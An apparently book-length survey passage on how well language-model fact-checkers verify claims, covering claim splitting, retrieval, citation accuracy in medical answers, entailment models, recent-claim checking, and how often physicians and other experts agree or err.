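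How a text is split can matter more than whether it is split. On a set of ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini had a balanced accuracy of 65.3% without splitting, 67.3% with VeriScore's method and 57.9% with FActScore's. Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4o find and fix missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning in the FActScore-style sub-claims, which raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0%.

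Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with much newer models on short claims that came with their evidence. The largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, had an F1 of 86.2% without splitting, compared with 85.9% when claims were split with TriQua and 83.6% with VeriScore. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, not splitting beat TriQua by about four points. Most of that gap came from true claims that TriQua rejected because one part failed, as expected under the strict rule. But in a sample of 50 errors, flawed or ambiguous reference labels were also a main cause.

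*CREDENCE* reports the opposite result. Tran and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to split claims and a version of it with extra training to check them. The table gives the accuracy on five public datasets.

| Dataset | No splitting | CREDENCE splitting | FActScore-style splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
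| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |

The gain from splitting ranges from 0.2 points on FEVER, where claims are already simple, to 25.8 points on SciFact. Tran and colleagues argue that scientific claims combine several assertions, so strong evidence for two can hide a contradiction of a third.

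This mechanism is plausible, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gain. By the paper's count, only 12% of the SciFact claims use a conjunction to join separate assertions. The test had 64 supported and 124 refuted claims, so a checker that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%, well above the 54% the actual checker scored without splitting. Without splitting, the checker was evidently accepting far too many claims, and any method that made it reject more would have helped.

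The rule for combining verdicts therefore matters a great deal, and the paper gives two different ones. One passage describes a majority vote among the sub-claims, and another describes a strict rule under which a single refuted sub-claim refutes the whole claim. In the paper's main example, the evidence supports two sub-claims and contradicts one, so only the strict rule gives the right answer.

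In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the evidence could explain the conflicting results. They split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators gave each sub-claim a verdict and marked the sentences in news articles that justified it. Qwen3-14B then classified the original rumours as true or false. This step excluded rumours whose truth was never established. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours.

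| What the model received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, all the evidence | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.549 | 0.622 |
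| Sub-claims with Qwen's verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 | 0.441 |
| Sub-claims with Qwen's verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.596 | 0.643 |

The only clear gain, 6.3 points of macro-F1, came when the model received both matched evidence for each sub-claim and correct human verdicts on the sub-claims. No automatic system has those verdicts, and without them, matched evidence gave a lower macro-F1 than not splitting.

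With Qwen's own verdicts and matched evidence, macro-F1 was about three points higher than without splitting. That could easily be noise, because the results varied by about as much between runs and came from a smaller test set. Qwen caught only 31% of the false sub-claims, and only 28% of the sub-claims it called false were actually false. These unreliable verdicts seem to be at least as big an obstacle as the matching of evidence, which is the problem named in the paper's title.

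Akhter and colleagues also tried splitting on two other datasets, without verdicts or matched evidence. Macro-F1 fell by 6.7 points on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and by a statistically insignificant 1.1 points on COVID-Fact.

These studies conflict less than they appear to, because splitting helps a checker that is weak or accepts too many claims, but tends to hurt a strong checker that already has the right evidence. A developer with a strong checker should probably have it check each claim whole, with all its qualifiers, and name the part that fails, as TriQua's checker does. Sub-claims may still be useful as search queries, but the tests that supplied the evidence couldn't measure this.

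### What the text leaves out

Splitting a text into small claims doesn't reveal missing facts, because the checker sees only what the author wrote. Measuring completeness requires a separate list of what a good answer should contain.

Jafari and colleagues build this list automatically. Their system retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and removes duplicates. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic, and the system combines the two ratings into a weight. Factual recall is the share of the listed facts that the answer covers, and weighted recall is the covered facts' share of the total weight.

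Suppose the list for drug B includes the stroke result and the bleeding risk, each with a weight of 1, the number of patients, with a weight of 0.5, and the trial's location, with a weight of 0.25. A briefing that omits only the bleeding risk has a recall of 3/4, or 75%, but a weighted recall of 1.75/2.75, or 64%. The weights make the omission lower the score more, though a manager would surely consider it more serious than a score of 64% suggests.

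A plain list of facts doesn't suit every question. A good answer to which dishes use a certain ingredient names several, but no particular dish is essential. Instructions for preparing a dish must give the steps in the right order. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to turn such requirements into simple checks. A list of seven dishes becomes one important check that the answer names at least two, plus a less important check for each dish. A recipe gets a check for each step and another for their order.

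Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. A language model drafted the checks from web sources and people revised them, leaving about 15 per question. Missing a fact scores zero, while contradicting one costs two points and also counts double in the total. An answer that meets seven of ten equally important checks and misses three scores 0.70. If it contradicts one of those three instead of missing it, the score is

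(7 − 2) / (7 + 2 + 2) ≈ 0.45

Omissions were much more common than contradictions. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer, at 2.6%, but missed 39%. Both models are now superseded. Some omissions happened because a model didn't recognise the subject of the photograph. When the questions named the subject in words, Gemini's overall score rose from 58.7% to 73.7%.

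Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the checks, so they may have favoured the facts it tends to mention. Two other judges also ranked it first, but they used the same checks, so their agreement doesn't rule out this bias.

Similarly, if a model wrote both the drug B briefing and the list of facts it should contain, it might well leave the bleeding out of both, and the briefing would then score as complete.

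## When does retrieved evidence settle a claim?

Retrieval, which means searching a document collection or the web for evidence, gives a checker information beyond what it learned in training. Retrieved evidence settles a claim when a sound, current source supports the whole claim and a fair search finds no comparable evidence against it. Checkers often accept a passage merely because it is about the right subject.

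### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose a checker is given the claim that a trial of 1,200 patients found that drug B cut strokes by 30% compared with drug A. The checker starts by writing search queries, such as "drug B drug A stroke trial". At least one query, such as "drug B no reduction in strokes", should target contrary evidence, because searching only for the claim's words tends to find pages that repeat it.

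The search returns documents, and the checker has to choose passages from them. A lexical search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. It handles names and numbers well but could miss a passage that calls strokes "cerebrovascular events". A semantic search turns the claim and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks passages by how similar the lists are. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, combine the two scores:

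R = αS + (1 − α)B

S is the semantic score and B the lexical one, both scaled from 0 to 1. α is set to 0.9, the value that worked best on 166 scientific claims. With this setting, the top-ranked sentence was one that annotators had marked as evidence in 56% of cases, and the top five included such a sentence in 94%. Word matching alone did nearly as well on the top five, at 93%. But the program was given the right abstract and only had to pick sentences from it, which is far easier than finding the right paper among millions.

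The checker then tests whether the passages entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. If they do neither, it can search again with new queries or abstain by returning "not enough evidence". *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system that works this way. A language model plans the queries, summarises the web pages it finds, combines the evidence, searches again if necessary and gives a verdict. With a very small model, Qwen3-4B, the system was right on 76.4% of the claims in AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, and beat earlier systems built on much larger models such as GPT-4o. The comparison is uneven, since ClaimCheck searched the live web and the earlier systems used fixed collections, but it suggests that a well-organised search can make up for a weaker model.

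Searching again also gives a false claim another chance to pass. Suppose each search has a 5% chance of returning a misleading passage that the checker takes as support. A checker that keeps searching until it finds support will accept 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of false claims within ten searches. It is safer to fix the number of searches in advance and weigh everything they return.

Abstaining is useful only if the system does it. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audits how chatbots respond to false claims in the news. In 2025 it found that the chatbots had stopped declining to answer and that 35% of their answers were wrong.

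### The text's own citations and the wider literature

A checker can open the sources that a text cites, or ignore them and search for the best evidence anywhere. Opening the cited sources takes less work and shows readers whether they can rely on the links. But it misses evidence the author didn't cite, such as a later trial in which drug B had no effect, so an author who cites only favourable papers can pass every check. It also requires the text to have citations. In a BBC study that Tech Brew (2025) covered, 72% of Gemini's answers about the news had sourcing problems, which included having no sources at all, compared with 15% for Perplexity and Copilot.

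A search of the wider literature can find the missing trial, but it can also hide a bad citation. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that reported that an mRNA vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure is roughly correct, and the model named the right trial, but the PubMed number it gave leads to an ophthalmology paper that never mentions a vaccine. A checker that searched the literature would accept the claim without noticing that the cited paper doesn't support it. The literature also lacks many of the documents that briefings depend on, such as a hospital's own accounts or an engineer's inspection notes, so the checker would label many true claims "not enough evidence".

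The two checks answer different questions, so a tool that runs both should report both verdicts instead of merging them.

### Do the citations in medical answers support their sentences?

The best-known early measurement comes from SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. It uses a language model to check whether the web pages cited in a medical answer support its statements, and doctors' independent assessments backed up the results. Depending on the model, about 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Web search helped, but even when GPT-4 used it, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

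Those models are long out of date. Jeong tested newer ones as agents that could search ten biomedical databases before answering unsolved research questions. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations they produced led nowhere, so invented references had almost disappeared. Of the citations that led to a real paper, 15.9% didn't support the claim according to one LLM judge, and 10.6% according to a judge from a different model family. The judges read the same material, yet their totals differ by roughly 250 citations, and Jeong has not yet compared either judge with medical experts.

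Jeong suggests that citing a real but irrelevant paper may be more dangerous than citing an invented one, because a reader who clicks the link and sees a genuine article is more likely to trust the claim. This is still a hypothesis, but it seems plausible for readers who only check that the link works.

*Med-V1* (2026) reports a far higher error rate. When its researchers told GPT-5 to cite PubMed numbers directly, 85.7% of the citations that matched a real article didn't support the claim even partially, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4o. The most likely reason for the gap is that Jeong's agents could look papers up. A PubMed number is an arbitrary string of digits, so a model that writes one from memory will often give the number of a real article about something else. The *Med-V1* figures also come from a small automatic checker. On citations labelled by human experts, its two versions were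 right 73% and 75% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.

A developer can avoid many of the worst citation errors by having the program copy each paper's identifier from the search result instead of letting the model generate it. This guarantees that the link leads to a paper the model retrieved, though the paper may still not support the sentence that cites it.

### When the search misses the right document

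Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search over 14 consecutive days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in that day's BBC News reports in six languages. The chatbots were answering questions, not checking claims, but they had to find and read evidence in the same way. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. However, the multiple-choice format inflated the scores. Without web search, the models still got 51% to 61% right, when random guessing among five options would give 20%. In a smaller test without options, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 points.

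Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the chatbot failed to find relevant enough material in 38.8% of cases. In another 32.7%, it answered from a source on the same subject that gave different facts. When a chatbot found a correct source, it nearly always extracted the right answer.

One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%. A chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site with the widely repeated figure of 10% to 12%. The study counts this as an error because the question was about the BBC article. For a fact-checker, though, the two sources disagree, and the right response is to report the conflict and find out how each figure was calculated. Some of the 32.7% may be similar disagreements between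 sources.

Accuracy was 79% for Hindi and 89% to 91% for the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A checker would have the same problem with a policy briefing about an Indian state, because it would tend to compare local claims with whatever English-language sources cover.

Sometimes the operator of a search tool doesn't have permission to read the document needed to check a claim. The BBC, for example, restricts automated access to its site. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Stanford HAI attributes the difference at least partly to how far each company respects such restrictions. A verdict of "not enough evidence" can therefore mean that the evidence exists but the tool couldn't access it. A good tool would list the sources it couldn't open.

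False claims are harder to search for than true ones, because the query may contain the false detail. Suzgun and colleagues rewrote some questions to include one subtle mistake, such as a statement attributed to the wrong person. The four leading models scored 88% to 96% on the original questions but only 19% to 70% on the rewritten ones. Gemini 3 Pro detected the mistake most often, 80% of the time. Grok 4 detected it only 59% of the time but gave the most correct answers, because its search often found the real facts anyway. A checker has to do well on this kind of input, because false claims are the most important ones to catch.

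### When the passage lacks the decisive detail

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether a model can quote the words that prove its claim. They gave 14 models the same sections of heart and diabetes guidelines and asked 222 clinical questions. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked that the quotation appeared in the guideline. An LLM judge, which saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, decided whether the quotations supported every point in the claim.

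Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini did best, with full support for 78.3% of its claims. In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, a model might write that a patient should start treatment and return within a month, but quote only the sentence about starting treatment.

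Opus 5 mostly had the evidence for its claims but quoted too little of it. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A low score on this test is therefore poor evidence that a model's claims are wrong, though a doctor who reads only the quotation still can't confirm them. Zhang and colleagues found that longer sentences, which contain more points to support, explain some but not all of the gap between models.

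A checker that works from search snippets, the few lines a search engine displays, has the same problem. The snippet may include the 30% reduction but leave out the next sentence, which limits that result to patients under 60. In the DeepFact study (described in the next section), a checker that read whole documents scored 83.4%, compared with 55.9% for one that searched for snippets. Reading whole papers costs more. A sensible compromise is to start with passages and open the full document whenever a passage supports only part of the claim.

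### When a passage supports only part of the claim

A checker can also reach the right verdict from a passage that doesn't justify it. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measure how often this happens. They use a separate model, trained to recognise entailment, to find the share of all "supported" claims whose cited passage entails the claim. A "supported" verdict with no usable passage counts as a failure.

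In one study, three small open models judged claims from four datasets and cited their evidence. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged 67.4% of the claims in a dataset called DP, but the passages it cited justified only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts. Across models and datasets, the justified share ranged from 29.7% to 68.7%.

Some of the unjustified verdicts rest on passages about the right subject but the wrong date, quantity or event. Others combine passages that don't belong together. Suppose one article reports that a trial of drug B enrolled 1,200 patients, and another reports that drug B cut strokes by 30% in a different, much smaller trial. Together they seem to support the claim that drug B cut strokes by 30% in a trial of 1,200 patients, but no trial found that. A checker can easily miss this error when it splits a claim and looks for evidence for each part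 separately.

The true gap is probably smaller than these figures, because the entailment test is strict. On the two datasets where people had marked the evidence, about 88% of the models' "supported" verdicts were correct by the human labels. The entailment test accepted only about 59% of those correct verdicts, though about 98% of the verdicts it accepted were correct. So 29.7% is a lower bound, and the true figure may be well above it. Dey and Collomosse had no comparable human labels for DP, where the checker has to combine several retrieved documents and the test is more likely to err.

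Their remedy has the model copy the exact words that answer who, what, when, where, why and how, and then compare those words with the full claim. A fixed rule can overturn the verdict if no three-sentence passage in the evidence clearly entails the claim. For Llama on DP, this raised the justified share from 29% to 82% on held-out claims, or to 71% when measured with a second entailment model that the rule did not use. Accuracy fell from 67.5% to 57.7%.

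Whether the stricter rule is worth the lost accuracy depends on why the original verdicts were right. If the model recognised true claims from its training, nobody could have confirmed those verdicts from the evidence, and the same accuracy might not carry over to unfamiliar claims. The stricter rule also rejected some claims that the evidence did support, but it still seems worth using for a drug dose.

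### When the source is weak, outdated or copied

Even a passage that entails the whole claim may come from an unreliable source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose from whether it exists and supports the claim. Adequacy depends on the study's design, how current it is, which patients it covered and who published it. Most of the scores in this section don't measure adequacy. An entailment test gives the same result for a press release and a large randomised trial if both contain the same sentence about drug B.

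Old pages stay online after the facts change. In 2024 a chatbot said that British political parties must declare donations above £7,500. That threshold had risen to £11,180 in November 2023, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*. A checker that found an older page would have confirmed the wrong number.

The problem persists in newer systems. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its AI benchmark. Staff assessed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. Several chatbots also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such a claim can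 be wrong for a reader in Scotland even if its source is correct and current.

A program can catch some outdated or retracted evidence by comparing dates, preferring the latest version of a guideline and checking whether a journal has retracted a paper. Retractions are the easiest to catch because publishers issue formal notices. Detecting that a newer trial has undermined an older, unretracted one is harder because it requires another search.

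Several sources that agree may all have copied one original. The formula for the effective number of votes, from the discussion of panels, applies here too. If five news articles draw heavily on the same press release and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they are worth

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent sources. The widely repeated 10% to 12% figure for Indian sailors could have many pages behind it and only one original estimate. A checker should trace each figure back to whoever first measured it and count that once. People can also plant false pages for search tools to find, which makes raw counts of agreeing pages even less trustworthy.

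### Entailment models and language models compared

After retrieving passages, a checker can use a small entailment model or a general language model to compare them with the claim. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested both in November 2026 on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. The entailment model, a version of DeBERTa, judged one sentence at a time, while three open language models read the same five sentences together. The researchers expected to reduce mistakes by accepting a verdict only when both kinds of model agreed and otherwise returning "not enough evidence".

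| Checker | Macro-F1 alone | Macro-F1 if both must agree | "Supported" verdicts that were wrong, alone | "Supported" verdicts that were wrong, both agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 6% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 13% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 25% | 18% |
| Entailment model | 0.32 | | 44% | |

Requiring agreement lowered the overall score of every language model. With Qwen3, it corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. The rule did help the two weaker models if the main concern is avoiding false acceptances. Mistral's share of wrong "supported" verdicts fell from 25% to 18%, but it accepted only 62% of the supported claims instead of 82%. Qwen3 did not improve on this measure because it already tended to return "not enough evidence", which it did for a third of the claims that the evidence supported.

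The entailment model scored only 0.32, in large part because of how the researchers combined its results. They compared only the probabilities of entailment and contradiction and ignored the probability that a sentence was neutral. On one claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, and the remaining 3% split 55 to 45 in favour of entailment. Because 55% was above the threshold of 52%, the program called the claim supported. The researchers had chosen that threshold using claims that all had evidence for or against them, so the tuning did not reward abstaining.

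On the 448 claims from SciFact, all of which had enough evidence to settle them, the entailment model was right 74% of the time, similar to the language models' 70% to 78%. On the clinical claims, most of which lacked enough evidence, the entailment model was right 27% of the time and the language models 79% to 84%. So a cheap entailment model may be good enough when somebody has already found the right passage. The language models' main advantage in this test was recognising when the passages didn't settle the claim. The three language models are small and mostly old, and a current one would probably widen the gap.

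### Claims less than a day old

All these methods depend on somebody having written down the evidence. For a claim about this morning's events, there may be two short news reports and a lot of speculation. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* concludes that giving models a curated database of evidence is currently the most promising approach, but warns that results on breaking news could be worse than in its tests, which mostly used older claims. A curated database helps least with breaking news because its curators need time to add evidence.

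*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system for checking recent claims. It searches the web for news, uses language models to judge whether each item supports the claim, and calls the claim supported if a large enough share of the items do. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks. Using only mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

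The researchers then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old, and compared their verdicts with RealTiCheck's. When the system required support from 25% of the evidence, its F1 for supported claims was 0.83, rising to 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous. When it required 75%, its precision was 0.88, so about one in eight of the claims it called supported were not supported according to the fact-checkers.

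This is a more realistic test than most, but the score of 0.83 covers only the supported claims, so it can't be compared with the benchmark score of 0.81. It also depends on the base rate. If the professionals had found 70% of the claims supported, a program that called every claim supported would have scored 0.82. The precision of 0.88 also depends on the base rate, but it is more informative for someone deciding whether to publish. The system also gives the same verdict to contradicted claims and claims that merely lack evidence, and the second group is probably large for fresh claims.

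The lower threshold, 25%, has another weakness with breaking news. If RealTiCheck finds eight articles, only two need to support the claim, and early in a story both may be reprints of one agency report. The professionals also had only the evidence available at the time, so a claim on which they and the system agreed might still turn out to be false a week later.

Publishing a professional fact-check doesn't always stop chatbots from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and multiple models repeated the misinformation both before and after the charity published its corrections. Missing evidence therefore can't explain all of the failures.

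Answers also change from one day to the next. In its ten-week benchmark, Full Fact found a handful of clear consistency failures, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. It scores consistency separately from factual accuracy, which is sensible because an answer should change when a policy changes. A verdict may change because of new evidence, different search results or chance variation in the model's output. A checker that stores the date and the exact passages behind each verdict lets an editor tell these causes apart. If the passages are the same on two days but the verdict differs, the evidence didn't settle the claim for that checker on either day.

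## How reliable is expert review?

If the evidence a checker finds doesn't settle a claim, the usual next step is to ask an expert. Experts also supply many of the reference labels used to compute the scores in earlier sections, so their mistakes distort those scores too.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. Two engineers may both approve a rusty beam because they took its dimensions from the same outdated drawing. Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy because it requires only two reviewers, while measuring accuracy requires claims already known to be true or false.

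Disagreement between experts puts a lower limit on their error rate. If two experts disagree on 20% of yes-or-no claims that have a right answer, one of them is wrong each time, so they are wrong at least 10% of the time on average. The same reasoning applies to LLM judges that changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places.

### How often experts agree

Doctors often disagree in ordinary practice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites two studies of pathologists diagnosing breast biopsies. In a study by Elmore and colleagues, concordance was 75.3% overall but only 48% on atypia, a borderline category. In a study by Jackson and colleagues, pathologists diagnosed the same biopsies on two occasions, and on atypia they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. The two studies made different comparisons, but if pathologists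 are this inconsistent with themselves, differences between schools of thought probably don't explain most of the disagreement on atypia.

Peer review has a similar problem. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran experiments in 2014 and 2021, each time having two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

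Those two figures fit together because most papers are rejected. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100, and half of its choices are also on the other committee's list. They then disagree on 25 papers. Two committees that picked 25 papers at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions, so the kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, is

(0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33

### HealthBench and its physicians

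OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, provides a much larger set of expert verdicts, and they concern AI-written text. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, HealthBench has 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria for judging a chatbot's replies. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. A language model decides which criteria each reply meets.

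OpenAI also had physicians grade some of the replies to compare the model's verdicts with theirs. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. Most cases had verdicts from two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of the verdicts were positive, two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which makes kappa about 0.36, close to the figure for the NeurIPS committees.

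To find the source of the disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each verdict as an overall average, plus adjustments for how lenient the physician is and how easy the criterion is to meet, plus a remainder. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, the criterion for 15.8%, and the remainder for 81.8%. A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians therefore can't be the main cause, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

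Because the model has no term for the case, the remaining 81.8% of the variance includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between good and bad replies, which both physicians may have recognised. A rough calculation separates the two. With two physicians per case, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60% of the total variance, and a little over 20 of the 81.8 percentage points come from differences between cases on which the physicians agreed.

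Missing information was one of the few things that predicted disagreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Genuine medical uncertainty makes no difference to whether physicians agree. They can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good reply should explain this. It is harder for them to agree on how a reply should handle missing context. If a patient asks whether a painkiller is safe with "my blood pressure tablets", one physician may accept a general answer while another fails it for not asking which tablets.

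Giving reviewers more context would probably help, but these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty also explains very little, since none of the 300 pairwise comparisons between specialties showed a significant difference.

### The best score a checker can reach

These disagreements limit how well any checker can score. Suppose a developer compares a checker with one physician's verdicts, chosen at random from the two on each case. The checker can match every verdict on which the physicians agree, but on a split case it has only a 50% chance of matching the chosen one. Its best possible score is

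77.5% + 22.5% / 2 ≈ 89%

The true limit for new physicians is probably lower, because some pairs will have agreed by chance on cases that would divide a larger group. A checker that scores 85% against such labels may therefore have almost no room to improve, even though it appears to get 15% of cases wrong.

This limits how often a checker can match the physicians' labels, but the checker could be right more often than that. If the physician overlooks a dangerous drug interaction and the checker catches it, the checker loses a point. Borgohain and Mariathas report a finding from the original HealthBench paper that has the same problem. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that the model can stand in for one more physician but doesn't show that either is right.

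Adding more physicians per case would help if the disagreements come from careless mistakes, because a majority vote would correct most of them. If physicians have different ideas of a good reply, more votes would only measure the disagreement more precisely. Showing physicians the same case twice, as Jackson and colleagues did with biopsies, would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the HealthBench physicians judged a case twice.

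### How physicians score on medical rubrics

OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes it in a larger set of medical tests, describes 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, each with its own rubric written by physicians. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is adjusted for LLM judges' bias towards long replies.

Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that OpenAI asked physicians to answer the questions in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access. The physicians scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4.

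The rubrics assess qualities such as communication and completeness as well as accuracy, as OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* explains. A short, correct answer can therefore score badly, and the physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't mean that they were wrong more than half the time. The test also contains 3.5 times the usual share of the hardest conversations. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* adds that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

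Physicians also scored low on a Chinese test that Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *ClinConsensus*. It has 2,500 cases in 36 specialties, with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. Physicians from leading hospitals wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria. As in HealthBench Professional, the cases were harder than usual, because the researchers had removed the ones AI models did well on.

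Zheng and colleagues used this average to set a threshold. An answer that meets s of the 30 criteria scores

max(0, s − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 15 criteria therefore scores 29%, and one that meets nine scores zero. The median physician's answer met nine criteria, so at least half of the physicians' own answers would have scored zero. The researchers rightly caution that their measure isn't a pass mark for clinical use.

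ClinConsensus tested whether physicians agree on the grading. Two separate groups of physicians graded the same answers from 11 AI models, making 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The groups agreed with an average macro-F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes. Criteria written for each case may have helped, but the comparison is loose because about half of the ClinConsensus verdicts were positive, compared with 77% in HealthBench, and this affects the F1 scores.

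Agreement was lowest, at 0.71 and 0.72, on answers by Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Answers with low agreement were often broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Some graders may credit an implied warning while others want it stated. A rubric could prevent some of these disagreements by specifying whether an implied point counts.

### Are the experts right?

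In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health, education and environmental engineering. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty. AI agents answered the questions with deep research reports, which are long, cited and based on many sources. Each student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged about 40 sentences in each.

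These sentences included 143 hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of them. For example, they changed a sentence that listed perseverance "among the factors" linked to language learners' listening scores to call it the primary factor. In another sentence, they swapped the findings of two papers. The other 23 claims were narrow statements, such as a single statistic, that the researchers had confirmed in the cited source. Working alone, the students judged only 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence.

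A checker that marked every hidden claim "unsupported" would have scored 120 out of 143, or 84%. The students scored far lower, making 56 mistakes. At most 23 of those mistakes were rejections of true claims, so the students accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors. They were specialists checking reports in their own fields, and they still accepted 28% to 47% of the errors.

Their error rate on ordinary claims was probably lower than the headline suggests, because most ordinary claims are true. Suppose an expert catches 55% of unsupported claims and accepts 90% of supported ones. On the hidden claims, this expert would score

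(120 × 0.55 + 23 × 0.90) / 143 ≈ 61%

Without the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test were unsupported. On those claims the same expert would score

0.27 × 0.55 + 0.73 × 0.90 ≈ 81%

The study was also small. It covered 15 reports at three per student, which implies that only five students produced these results. More senior experts might do better, though Huang and colleagues chose students partly because faculty members in a pilot were often less attuned to fine details.

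### Auditing an AI checker's evidence

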